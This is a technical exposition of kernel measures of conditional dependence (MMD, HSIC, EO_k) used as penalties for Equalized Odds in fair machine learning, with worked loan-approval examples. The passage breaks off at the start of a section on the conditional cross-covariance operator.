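# Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence as Penalties for Equalized Odds

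## Equalized Odds and the kernel tools used to measure dependence

Equalized Odds is a fairness criterion that requires a model's prediction to be independent of a sensitive attribute, such as race or age, among people who share the same true outcome. If the attribute, outcome and prediction each take two values, comparing error rates between the groups is enough to check this. That comparison doesn't work for ages, incomes or several attributes at once, so some researchers use kernel methods, which measure how similar people are instead of sorting them into groups. These methods produce a single number for how far a model is from Equalized Odds, and training can reduce that number along with the prediction error.

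Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans for two groups of 1,000 applicants each. Let A be the applicant's group, Y the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not) and Ŷ the model's prediction (1 means approval).

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Would default | 200 | 500 |
| Approvals among those who would repay | 720 (90%) | 450 (90%) |
| Approvals among those who would default | 40 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
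| Approvals overall | 760 (76%) | 550 (55%) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 82% |

This model satisfies Equalized Odds. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined the criterion as a conditional independence:

$$\hat Y \perp A \mid Y .$$

That is, for any value y of the true outcome, the distribution of Ŷ among people with Y = y is the same whatever their A. A single probability fixes the distribution of a binary Ŷ, and a binary Y leaves only two cases to check, so for two groups the definition shrinks to

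$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,\,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,\,Y=y),\qquad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

With y = 1 this equates the true positive rates (90% in the table), and with y = 0 the false positive rates (20%).

Demographic parity and calibration are closely related to equalized odds, and Liu, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) write all three as independence statements in *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes*. Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of A without conditioning on Y. The bank violates it by approving 76% of one group and 55% of the other. Calibration requires Y to be independent of A given Ŷ. The bank also violates this, because an approved applicant from group 0 is more likely to repay than one from group 1. Such conflicts between criteria usually arise when repayment rates differ between groups, as del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes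 (2020) explain in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*.

Hardt and colleagues preferred Equalized Odds to demographic parity for two reasons. Demographic parity lets a bank pick qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. It also rules out the perfect predictor Ŷ = Y whenever the groups repay at different rates, whereas Equalized Odds always permits it. For binary variables, they also showed how to repair a model without retraining it. The repair replaces the model's decision with a randomised one that depends on the original prediction and the group, so the bank must know each applicant's A when it decides. A linear program in four unknowns finds the probabilities that equalise the true and false positive rates across groups at the lowest loss.

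### Where error rates stop working

The definition of Equalized Odds covers variables of any type, but comparing rates between groups doesn't work when the variables are continuous. If A is age and Y is a credit limit, hardly any two customers share a value of either, so there are no groups within which to compute a rate. The usual workaround is to bin both variables, but Liu and colleagues note that binning discards order, leaves cells with little data and makes the answer depend on the thresholds.

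Measuring unfairness by the largest gap in approval rates between age bins ignores the order of the bins, so a steady decline with age looks as unfair as a haphazard scatter of the same rates. Binning can also leave too few people in each cell. Ten age bins and ten credit-limit bins make 100 cells, so a sample of 2,000 customers puts 20 people in each on average. A rate of 50% estimated from 20 people has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and two cells with identical true rates will often differ by 15 points by chance. Wider bins put more people in each cell but can hide the disparity. Suppose that among comparable customers a bank approves 60% of people in their twenties, 80% in their thirties, 60% in their forties and 80% in their fifties, with equal numbers in each decade. A single cut at 40 gives 70% on both sides, which hides the 20-point gap between decades. *Unbiased Binning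 for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) treats the choice of bins as a fairness problem in its own right, since poor binning can magnify bias in later analysis.

Several attributes at once raise a separate difficulty. Imagine that among applicants who would repay, the bank approves 90% of younger men, 50% of older men, 50% of younger women and 90% of older women, and that the four groups are equally large. Men and women both have a true positive rate of 70%, and so do the young and the old. A check on sex passes and a check on age passes, while older men and younger women fare 40 points worse than everyone else. In symbols,

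$$\hat Y\perp (A_1,A_2)\mid Y \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \hat Y\perp A_1\mid Y \ \text{ and } \ \hat Y\perp A_2\mid Y,$$

and the arrow does not run backwards. Liu and colleagues borrow the name "fairness gerrymandering" for models that pass each separate check and fail the joint one. They add a practical complaint, which is that one penalty per attribute also means one more weight per attribute to tune against all the others. Joint protection needs a measure of dependence that takes the whole vector of attributes as a single variable.

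### Kernels, feature maps and the RKHS

Covariance measures only linear dependence between two numerical variables. Kernel methods extend it by applying the same calculation to many transformations of each variable together. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) reviews this construction, and the definitions below follow it.

A kernel is a similarity function k(u, u′) that equals an inner product of feature vectors:

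$$k(u,u')=\langle \phi(u),\phi(u')\rangle .$$

The feature map φ turns each value u into a feature vector, and an inner product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. For example, for single numbers, the kernel k(u, u′) = (uu′ + 1)² expands to 1 + 2uu′ + u²u′², which is the inner product of (1, √2·u, u²) and (1, √2·u′, u′²). This kernel compares u and u′ through a constant, a linear term and a square, and it can be computed without writing out the features. A feature map exists for every symmetric positive definite function, meaning one for which $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jk(u_i,u_j)\ge 0$ for any points $u_i$ and coefficients $c_i$.

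The kernel in commonest use here is the Gaussian,

$$k(u,u')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u-u'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

whose feature vector is infinitely long. The bandwidth σ sets the distance over which similarity fades. With ages and σ = 10 years, a 30-year-old and a 35-year-old have similarity 0.88, and a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old 0.01. Order and distance survive, and no cut point enters. For categories, a kernel that is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise does the same job. A product of kernels, one for each attribute, covers a vector of attributes: two people then count as similar only if they are alike in every respect, which is what joint protection calls for.

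Each kernel generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. It consists of weighted sums of the functions k(u, ·) together with their limits, and its defining feature is the reproducing property

$$f(u)=\langle f,k(u,\cdot)\rangle ,$$

so that evaluating a function at a point amounts to taking an inner product. For the kernel (uu′ + 1)² the RKHS contains exactly the quadratics a + bu + cu². One can store such a function as the vector (a, b/√2, c), and its inner product with (1, √2·u, u²) returns a + bu + cu², as it should. The RKHS of the Gaussian kernel contains smooth functions of far greater variety, built from bumps of width σ.

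### Comparing distributions

The mean embedding of a distribution P is the average feature vector of a variable U that follows it:

$$\mu_P=\mathbb E[\phi(U)],\qquad \hat\mu_P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n k(u_i,\cdot).$$

The reproducing property gives E[f(U)] = ⟨f, μ_P⟩ for every f in the RKHS, so the embedding determines the expectation of each such function. The estimate on the right has an error of order 1/√n. With the kernel (uu′ + 1)², the embedding is (1, √2·E[U], E[U²]), which contains only the mean and the second moment of U.

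A quadratic kernel can miss important differences between distributions. Suppose a model's standardised credit scores are −1 or 1, with equal probability, in one group, and −√2, 0 and √2, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, in the other. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the quadratic kernel gives them identical embeddings. Yet a bank that approves scores above 1.2 would reject everyone in the first group and accept a quarter of the second. A characteristic kernel always gives different distributions different mean embeddings. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic, as is the equal-or-not kernel on a finite set of categories, but linear and polynomial kernels are not.

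The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance between two mean embeddings. For independent draws U, U′ from P and W, W′ from Q,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2=\mathbb E[k(U,U')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(U,W)]+\mathbb E[k(W,W')].$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within each group with similarity across groups. Its name comes from an equivalent definition as the largest difference in means, E[f(U)] − E[f(W)], over all RKHS functions f of norm at most 1. For the two score distributions above, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives within-group similarities of 0.568 and 0.561 and an across-group similarity of 0.546, so MMD² ≈ 0.036. The difference between the group means, a common fairness penalty, is zero for these distributions. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) notes that equal means are necessary for demographic parity but do not guarantee it.

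### From covariance to HSIC

MMD compares two groups. A continuous attribute has no two groups to compare, and the cross-covariance operator fills the gap. With features φ for predictions and ψ for attributes, it is

$$C_{\hat YA}=\mathbb E[\phi(\hat Y)\otimes\psi(A)]-\mu_{\hat Y}\otimes\mu_A ,$$

where ⊗ forms the table of all products of an entry of one vector with an entry of the other. For finite feature vectors this is the ordinary covariance matrix between the features of Ŷ and those of A. The operator delivers the covariance of any pair of functions in the two spaces, through ⟨f, C g⟩ = Cov[f(Ŷ), g(A)]. If it is zero, no function of the prediction in the first space covaries with any function of the attribute in the second.

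The extra features can detect dependence that correlation misses. Suppose a third of applicants are young (A = −1), a third middle-aged (A = 0) and a third old (A = 1), and a model predicts Ŷ = 1 for the young and the old and Ŷ = 0 for the middle-aged. Age completely determines the prediction, but the correlation is zero because Ŷ = A² and Cov(Ŷ, A) = E[A³] − E[A²]E[A] = 0. If we represent A by the features (1, √2·A, A²) and leave Ŷ as it is, the cross-covariance becomes (0, 0, 2/9). The last entry is the variance of A², and its nonzero value shows the dependence.

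The Hilbert-Schmidt norm summarizes the operator as one number. For a matrix M, it is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This sum equals tr(MᵀM), where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For an operator, the formula is the same, using its entries in any orthonormal basis. The row above has squared norm (2/9)² ≈ 0.049.

Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, proposed the squared norm of the cross-covariance operator as a measure of dependence and named it the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC. Written with kernels k on predictions and l on attributes, and with (Ŷ′, A′) an independent copy of (Ŷ, A), it is

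$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\|C_{\hat YA}\|^2_{HS}=\mathbb E[k(\hat Y,\hat Y')\,l(A,A')]+\mathbb E[k(\hat Y,\hat Y')]\,\mathbb E[l(A,A')]-2\,\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E_{\hat Y'}[k(\hat Y,\hat Y')]\;\mathbb E_{A'}[l(A,A')]\big].$$

HSIC is also the squared MMD between the joint distribution of (Ŷ, A) and the product of their marginals. It is therefore zero exactly when Ŷ and A are independent, provided the product kernel is characteristic. With linear kernels, HSIC reduces to squared covariance, and *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) points out that zero covariance implies independence only for jointly Gaussian variables.

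To estimate HSIC from n people, compute the n × n matrices K and L of similarities between their predictions and between their attributes. Let H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. The product HKH subtracts row and column averages, which centres the features without anyone computing them. Then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac1{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH).$$

The trace multiplies the two centred matrices entry by entry and adds everything up, so the estimate is large when pairs of people who are unusually alike in age also get unusually similar predictions. For the three ages above, with Gaussian kernels and σ = 1, the centred matrices are

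$$HKH=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&-0.17&0.09\\-0.17&0.35&-0.17\\0.09&-0.17&0.09\end{pmatrix},\qquad HLH=\begin{pmatrix}0.47&-0.08&-0.39\\-0.08&0.16&-0.08\\-0.39&-0.08&0.47\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their entrywise products sum to 0.124, and dividing by 9 gives HSIC ≈ 0.014, which is positive even though the correlation is zero. This is also the population value, because each age makes up exactly a third of the applicants.

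The formula has a bias of order 1/n, and *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) describes another estimator without this bias. Computation time grows quadratically with n. In *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues (2007) turned HSIC into a significance test that also runs in quadratic time.

An HSIC value means little by itself, because it depends on σ and the group sizes as well as on the disparity. Raising σ from 1 to 10 in the three-age example lowers HSIC from 0.014 to about 0.00000004, although the applicants and the model stay the same. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p and the equal-or-not kernel on A, HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² times the squared MMD between the groups' predictions, so the same disparity produces a much smaller HSIC when one group is small. *FairSplit* (2026) proves a matching bound for any number of groups: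 the gap between the groups' average outputs is at most c·√HSIC, where the constant c depends on the shares of the two rarest groups. With two groups, c is 2.8 if they are equal in size and about 15 if one makes up 5% of the population, so the same HSIC allows a gap five times as large in the second case.

### HSIC as a fairness penalty

HSIC was twelve years old when Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, put it into the training loss of a regression model. An earlier method for classifiers had penalised an estimate of mutual information, which could handle only one sensitive variable and had no closed-form solution. HSIC removed both limits. In the linear version, with centred matrices X of features and **A** of sensitive attributes, an ordinary ridge parameter γ and a fairness weight λ, the fitted weights are

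$$\hat W=\Big(X^\top X+\gamma I+\frac{\lambda}{n^2}\,X^\top \mathbf A\mathbf A^\top X\Big)^{-1}X^\top Y .$$

The last term in the bracket is large in directions of feature space that covary with the sensitive attributes, so the model shrinks its weights in those directions and barely changes the others. In a 2017 synthetic test, the kernel version included the sensitive variable as an input and, at the same HSIC, had about 30% less prediction error than a model that omitted it. Omitting the variable worked worse because another input still carried its information.

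*Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues, 2019) examines what this penalty enforces. The closed-form solution depends on a linear kernel for the predictions, and with that kernel a zero penalty guarantees only that the average prediction is the same for every value of A. In the paper's example, a model can predict the same mean income for men and women but a wider spread for one sex, in which case the top tenth of predicted earners could all be of that sex. A Gaussian kernel on the predictions also penalises differences beyond the mean, but the solution then has no closed form. The paper also proposes a normalised version of HSIC, since the raw value changes with the kernel parameters and the units of measurement.

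Both papers aimed at demographic parity. Pérez-Suay and colleagues call a model "totally fair" if its predictions are independent of the sensitive features, a definition that does not involve the true outcome. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) also lists the two methods among those for demographic parity, and uses the 2017 penalty as a baseline on data with a ten-dimensional continuous sensitive attribute.

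All these methods share one template, and so do the conditional penalties that came later. For a model f with parameters θ and predictions Ŷ = f_θ(X), training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\hat D ,$$

where ℓ is the prediction loss, D̂ an estimate of dependence from the same data and λ ≥ 0 the penalty weight. Liu and colleagues arrive at it by relaxing a constrained problem, in which D̂ would have to equal zero. With smooth kernels, D̂ is a differentiable function of the predictions, so gradient descent can train a neural network on the sum as easily as on the loss alone. At λ = 0 the fairness term vanishes. A very large λ can drive the model towards predicting the same value for everybody, which makes any of these dependence measures zero and is useless to the bank. In between, λ sets the rate at which the model gives up accuracy for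 independence. Unlike the post-processing repair of Hardt and colleagues, the penalty needs A only during training, provided A is not itself an input. With HSIC between Ŷ and A as D̂, the template gives the 2017 and 2019 methods; Equalized Odds needs a different D̂, because HSIC also penalises the dependence on A that reaches Ŷ through Y.

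## Conditional independence and the measures that fall short of it

A penalty for Equalized Odds has to measure all the dependence between Ŷ and A except what comes from Y. Conditional independence is awkward to turn into a penalty because it requires Ŷ and A to be independent at each value of Y. In 1980 J. J. Daudin rewrote this condition as a set of unconditional expectations that must all be zero, and several kernel measures of conditional dependence are based on that result.

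### Daudin's characterisation

A function h(A, Y) is centred if its average is zero at every value of Y, so that E[h(A, Y) | Y] = 0. Subtracting a function's average given Y centres it. In the bank example, group 1 supplies 500 of the 1,300 applicants who would repay and 500 of the 700 who would default, so centring A gives A − 0.38 for applicants who would repay and A − 0.71 for those who would default.

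The symmetric form of Daudin's result centres both test functions. Ŷ is independent of A given Y if and only if

$$\mathbb E[g(\hat Y,Y)\,h(A,Y)]=0\quad\text{for all } g,h \text{ with } \mathbb E[g\mid Y]=0 \text{ and } \mathbb E[h\mid Y]=0 .$$

The one-sided form centres only one of them, and the other no longer involves Y:

$$\mathbb E[g(\hat Y)\,h(A,Y)]=0\quad\text{for all } g \text{ and all } h \text{ with } \mathbb E[h\mid Y]=0 .$$

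In both, g and h range over all functions with a finite mean square. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, prove that the two forms are equivalent, and the argument is short. Suppose the symmetric form holds, and take any g(Ŷ) and any centred h. Splitting g into its conditional average and the remainder gives

$$\mathbb E[g\,h]=\mathbb E\big[(g-\mathbb E[g\mid Y])\,h\big]+\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[g\mid Y]\;\mathbb E[h\mid Y]\big].$$

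The symmetric form makes the first term zero, and the second is zero because h is centred. For the converse, if h is centred, so is b(Y)h(A, Y) for any bounded function b, because b(Y) is constant once Y is fixed. The one-sided form therefore gives E[g(Ŷ) b(Y) h(A, Y)] = 0. The same holds for sums of the products g(Ŷ)b(Y), which can approximate any function of (Ŷ, Y) arbitrarily closely, including the centred ones in the symmetric form.

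The free choice of b is what makes the condition hold at each outcome separately. With binary variables, every centred function of (A, Y) has the form b(Y)(A − π_Y), where π_y = P(A=1 | Y=y). Taking g(Ŷ) = Ŷ turns the one-sided form into

$$\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} b(y)\,P(Y=y)\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y)\,\Delta_y=0,\qquad \Delta_y=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=y)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=y).$$

Here Δ₁ is the gap in true positive rates and Δ₀ is the gap in false positive rates. Since the sum must be zero for every b, both gaps must be zero, as Equalized Odds requires. If b were fixed at 1, only one weighted sum of the gaps would have to be zero.

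The one-sided form is convenient for training because the centred side can be the one that stays fixed as the model learns, as in CIRCE. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) instead centres the prediction side and trains against an adversary. Its method conditions on any variable the designer considers a fair basis for decisions, and yields Equalized Odds when that variable is the true outcome.

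Daudin's result also suggests a standard for any measure D of conditional dependence:

$$D=0\iff \hat Y\perp A\mid Y .$$

The penalty pushes training away from a fair model if D can be positive when Equalized Odds holds, and training can settle on an unfair model without penalty if D can be zero when Equalized Odds is violated.

### HSIC penalises the perfect predictor

HSIC fails this standard whenever the base rate, the share of people with Y = 1, differs between groups. The perfect predictor Ŷ = Y satisfies Equalized Odds, but in the bank example it approves everyone who would repay, which is 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. With the equal-or-not kernel on both variables and groups of the same size, HSIC is a quarter of the squared difference in approval rates, or 0.3²/4 = 0.0225.

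The bank's original model, with approval rates of 76% and 55%, also satisfies Equalized Odds. It makes more mistakes, yet its HSIC is only 0.21²/4 ≈ 0.011. This is no accident of the numbers. Under Equalized Odds both groups share one true positive rate (TPR) and one false positive rate (FPR), and the difference in approval rates factorises:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\big[P(Y=1\mid A=0)-P(Y=1\mid A=1)\big].$$

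The second factor depends only on the population, so training cannot change it. Among models that satisfy Equalized Odds, HSIC therefore grows with the square of TPR − FPR, which measures how well the model separates repayers from defaulters. HSIC is zero only when the two rates are equal and the prediction carries no information about Y. *FairBalance* (2021) points out that Equalized Odds becomes easier to achieve as a predictor becomes more accurate, whereas a low HSIC penalty becomes harder to achieve.

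Suppose training minimises the error rate plus λ times HSIC, with λ = 10. The perfect predictor scores 0 + 0.225 = 0.225. A model that rejects 200 of the 800 repayers in group 0 and is otherwise perfect has an error rate of 10% and approval rates of 60% and 50%, so it scores 0.100 + 0.025 = 0.125, and no model does better. (Approving 200 defaulters in group 1 would give the same score.) Its true positive rates are 75% in group 0 and 100% in group 1, so the penalty favours a model that violates Equalized Odds over one that satisfies it. As λ grows, the number of wrong decisions approaches 300, at which point approval rates are equal and HSIC is zero. HSIC can therefore be positive when a model satisfies Equalized Odds and zero when it doesn't.

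None of this is a defect if the aim is demographic parity. For Equalized Odds, any penalty that compares groups without conditioning on Y has the same fault, whichever kernel it uses. *FnRGNN* (2025), a method for graph neural networks, penalises the MMD between the two groups' internal representations, so it would also penalise a representation that encoded Y perfectly.

### Averaging over outcomes lets opposite gaps cancel

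An obvious repair is to compute the covariance between Ŷ and A separately at each value of Y, and then average:

$$\mathbb E_Y\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y,A\mid Y)\big]=\mathbb E\big[(\hat Y-\mathbb E[\hat Y\mid Y])(A-\mathbb E[A\mid Y])\big].$$

This solves the problem with the perfect predictor. If Ŷ = Y, then Ŷ is constant once Y is known, and every conditional covariance is zero. But covariances have signs. Take a population in which A and Y are balanced, so that each combination of group and outcome holds a quarter of the people, and a model with these approval rates:

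| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap | Covariance of Ŷ and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60% | 90% | +0.3 | +0.075 |
| Would default | 40% | 10% | −0.3 | −0.075 |

Each covariance is the gap times π_y(1 − π_y) = ¼, and the covariances average to zero. The model is right for 90% of group 1 but only 60% of group 0. This can easily happen when the bank's data are more informative about one group than the other. Both groups have an overall approval rate of 50%, so HSIC is also zero.

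A richer kernel on Ŷ or A doesn't help here because both variables are binary. Every function of Ŷ is a constant plus a multiple of Ŷ, and likewise for A, so if the conditional covariances of Ŷ and A average to zero over Y, so do those of any functions of Ŷ and A. In Daudin's terms, the average covariance tests only functions h(A) − E[h(A) | Y], where h cannot depend on Y, so b cannot be chosen freely.

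The same weakness affects a well-known statistical test, the generalised covariance measure, which regresses both variables on the conditioning variable and checks whether the residuals covary. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, note that it averages the dependence over the conditioning variable. They also prove a version of Daudin's theorem that shows what is missing. Ŷ and A are conditionally independent given Y if and only if

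$$\mathbb E_Y\big[w(Y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(f(\hat Y),g(A)\mid Y)\big]=0\quad\text{for all } f,\ g \text{ and } w .$$

The weight w can single out one outcome. In the table, setting w(1) = 1 and w(0) = 0 gives ½ × 0.075 = 0.0375, and this nonzero value shows the dependence.

Kernel measures obtain these weights by pairing A with Y and treating the extended variable (A, Y) as one. Functions of the pair include all products w(Y)g(A), and because w(Y) is constant given Y, it comes out of the conditional covariance:

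$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\hat Y),\,w(Y)g(A)\mid Y\big)=w(Y)\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\hat Y),g(A)\mid Y\big).$$

Extending one of the two variables is enough, for the same reason that Daudin's one-sided form is enough. *Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence* (Fukumizu, Gretton and colleagues, 2007) uses the pair in its conditional cross-covariance operator. It shows that without the pair, the operator compares the joint distribution of Ŷ and A only with an average over Y of P(Ŷ | Y)P(A | Y). For the model in the table, the joint probability that Ŷ = 1 and A = 1 is ¼(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.25. The average is ½ × 0.75 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.25 × 0.5, also 0.25, so the operator without the pair would not detect the disparity.

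How far the pairing prevents cancellation depends on the kernel for Y. Write c_y for the covariance at outcome y. With linear kernels on Ŷ and A, and a kernel k_Y on the outcome, the squared norm of the averaged covariance between Ŷ and the pair is

$$\sum_{y,y'}P(Y=y)\,P(Y=y')\,k_Y(y,y')\,c_y\,c_{y'} .$$

If k_Y is 1 everywhere, this is the square of the plain average, which is zero in the example. The equal-or-not kernel removes the cross terms and leaves a sum of squares, 0.0028. A Gaussian kernel gives values between these two. With σ = 1 the value is 0.0011, and with σ = 10 it is 0.000014, because a kernel that wide barely distinguishes repaying from defaulting. The value is still positive, as the theory guarantees, but a penalty that small will have little influence on training unless λ is very large. He and colleagues found a similar effect in hypothesis tests, where the choice of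 kernel for the conditioning variable strongly affects whether the test detects dependence.

### The EO_k statistic

Cancellation also affects a recent measure designed specifically for Equalized Odds. Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, a theoretical paper that appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, propose a statistic EO_k for binary A and Y. They apply it to a learned representation, meaning the internal features from which a network computes its prediction. The version here uses the prediction itself. Let μ_{a,y} be the mean embedding of Ŷ among people with A = a and Y = y, and let p_y = P(Y=y | A=0). Then

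$$\mathrm{EO}_k=\big\|\,(p_0\,\mu_{0,0}+p_1\,\mu_{0,1})-(p_0\,\mu_{1,0}+p_1\,\mu_{1,1})\,\big\| .$$

The first bracket is the mean embedding of all predictions in group 0. The second is the mean embedding group 1 would have if its base rate were the same as group 0's. EO_k is the MMD between these two mixtures.

Reweighting removes the fault in HSIC. For the perfect predictor, reweighting group 1 so that 80% repay gives it an approval rate of 80%, the same as group 0. For the bank's original model, the reweighted rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%, again the same as group 0. EO_k is correctly zero for both.

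To estimate it, draw n₀ predictions u_i from the first mixture and n₁ predictions v_j from the second. Ni and Huo suggest resampling within each outcome, so that in the bank example 80% of the draws from group 1 would be repayers. The estimate is then the usual one for a squared MMD:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EO}}_k^2=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}k(u_i,u_j)}{n_0(n_0-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}k(v_i,v_j)}{n_1(n_1-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}k(u_i,v_j)}{n_0n_1}.$$

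Computing the statistic requires comparing every pair of draws, so computation time grows with the square of n = n₀ + n₁, though linear-time approximations exist. The training loss includes λ times the squared statistic, because taking the square root would make the gradients unstable.

Ni and Huo also bound the estimation error for all the networks that training could choose from at once. A bound for one fixed network would not be enough, because training picks a network partly for its low estimated penalty. Let 𝓕 be the set of candidate networks, ν an upper bound on k(u, u), l the Lipschitz constant of the kernel (a limit on how steeply it changes), and ρ_a = n_a/n. With probability at least 1 − δ,

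$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\widehat{\mathrm{EO}}_k^2-\mathrm{EO}_k^2\big|\le 8\nu\max_a\frac1{\rho_a}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2\sqrt{2\pi}\,l}{n}\,\max_a\frac{1+\rho_a^{-1}}{\rho_a}\;\mathbb E[G(\mathcal F)] .$$

G(𝓕) is the Gaussian complexity, which measures how closely the networks in 𝓕 can fit pure noise. For feed-forward networks with d inputs, the whole bound shrinks in proportion to √((log d + log(1/δ))/n), so adding inputs loosens it only slightly.

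The rate is good, but the constants are large. With a Gaussian kernel (ν = 1), equal groups, δ = 0.05 and n = 2,000, the first term alone is 0.69. For binary predictions and σ = 1, the squared statistic cannot exceed 0.79, and a 30-point gap between the two mixtures makes it 0.071. The first term falls below 0.071 only when n reaches about 190,000. The theorem also assumes independent draws from the mixtures, but resampling can pick the same person more than once.

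Even a perfect estimate would leave a more basic problem, which becomes visible when the terms are regrouped by outcome:

$$\mathrm{EO}_k=\big\|\,p_0(\mu_{0,0}-\mu_{1,0})+p_1(\mu_{0,1}-\mu_{1,1})\,\big\| .$$

Equalized Odds makes both differences zero, so EO_k = 0 is necessary for it. It is not sufficient, because the two differences can cancel. Suppose half of group 0 would repay, and let Ŷ = Y in group 0 and Ŷ = 1 − Y in group 1. With φ the feature map of the kernel,

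$$\mu_{0,0}=\mu_{1,1}=\phi(0),\qquad \mu_{0,1}=\mu_{1,0}=\phi(1),\qquad \mathrm{EO}_k=\big\|\tfrac12(\phi(0)-\phi(1))+\tfrac12(\phi(1)-\phi(0))\big\|=0 .$$

The bank approves all repayers and no defaulters in group 0, and all defaulters and no repayers in group 1. Both error-rate gaps are the maximum 100 percentage points, yet EO_k is zero for any kernel.

The prediction loss would steer training away from that model, since it is wrong about everyone in group 1. Milder cases are more worrying, such as the model in the table above, which is right about 90% of one group and 60% of the other and also has EO_k = 0. The problem can also occur when the base rate is not one half. For binary predictions and a characteristic kernel, EO_k is zero whenever p₁Δ₁ + p₀Δ₀ = 0. If 80% of group 0 would repay, a 5-point gap in true positive rates cancels a 20-point gap of the opposite sign in false positive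 rates. The result also depends on which group is labeled 0. If 50% of the other group would repay and the labels are swapped, the same gaps leave a difference of 7.5 points between the mixtures, and EO_k is positive.

Ni and Huo do not discuss this cancellation, and no later work appears to have taken it up. They come closest in a proof, where a lower bound subtracts one weighted distance from the other and is therefore zero when the two are equal. They also state that minimising EO_k enforces both Equalized Odds and demographic parity when Y is independent of A. The counterexample refutes the claim about Equalized Odds, because it allows half of group 1 to repay too, which makes the base rates equal. With equal base rates, reweighting changes nothing and EO_k is the MMD between the groups' predictions, so minimising it enforces only demographic parity. Their inequality relating EO_k, demographic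 parity and accuracy does not depend on the mistaken claim.

### A separate MMD for each outcome

The cancellation disappears if the distances are squared before they are added:

$$D=\sum_y w_y\,\|\mu_{0,y}-\mu_{1,y}\|^2,\qquad w_y>0 .$$

Each term is a squared MMD between the two groups at one outcome, so none can be negative. With a characteristic kernel, D is zero exactly when the groups have the same distribution of predictions at every outcome, so it meets the standard for two groups and a categorical Y. With a Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 and equal weights of ½, D is 0.071 for the model in the table and 0.79 for the model that reverses those decisions in group 1. If the weights are p_y, D is at least EO_k², so reducing D to zero also reduces EO_k to zero. D takes no longer to compute than EO_k, because it compares only people who share an outcome and so needs fewer pairs. For a continuous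 attribute, an HSIC between Ŷ and A at each outcome can replace each MMD.

Some methods that don't use kernels also separate the outcomes. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) limits the difference in approval rates to ε at each outcome. Each limit fails with probability at most δ/2, so both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) computes each group's mean predicted probability within each true class and penalises the variance of those means. This keeps differences in separate classes from cancelling out, but comparing means can miss other differences between the groups' scores that an MMD with a Gaussian kernel would detect.

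Separating the data by outcome becomes impractical when Y takes many values. Neural networks usually train on small batches, and a batch of 256 people with ten outcomes and two groups averages about 13 people for each combination of outcome and group. Xu and colleagues warn that fitting a model separately to each subgroup risks overfitting for lack of data. He and colleagues observe that when Y is continuous, each value typically comes with a single pair (Ŷ, A), so there is nobody else with the same outcome for comparison.

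Binning Y leaves a smaller version of the problem with HSIC. Suppose Y is income, and in the bin from $20,000 to $40,000 one group averages $33,000 and the other $27,000. The perfect predictor then has different distributions in the two groups within that bin, and this difference increases the penalty as if it were unfairness. Narrower bins reduce the error but contain fewer people. A measure for continuous outcomes has to use data from people with nearby values of Y, which works only if the joint distribution of Ŷ and A changes smoothly with Y.

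## Measures built from the conditional cross-covariance operator

Regression lets a measure use data from people with nearby outcomes. Statisticians have long used it to remove the influence of a third variable from a covariance. With Y as that variable, the partial covariance of Ŷ and A is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y,A)-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y,Y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,A)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

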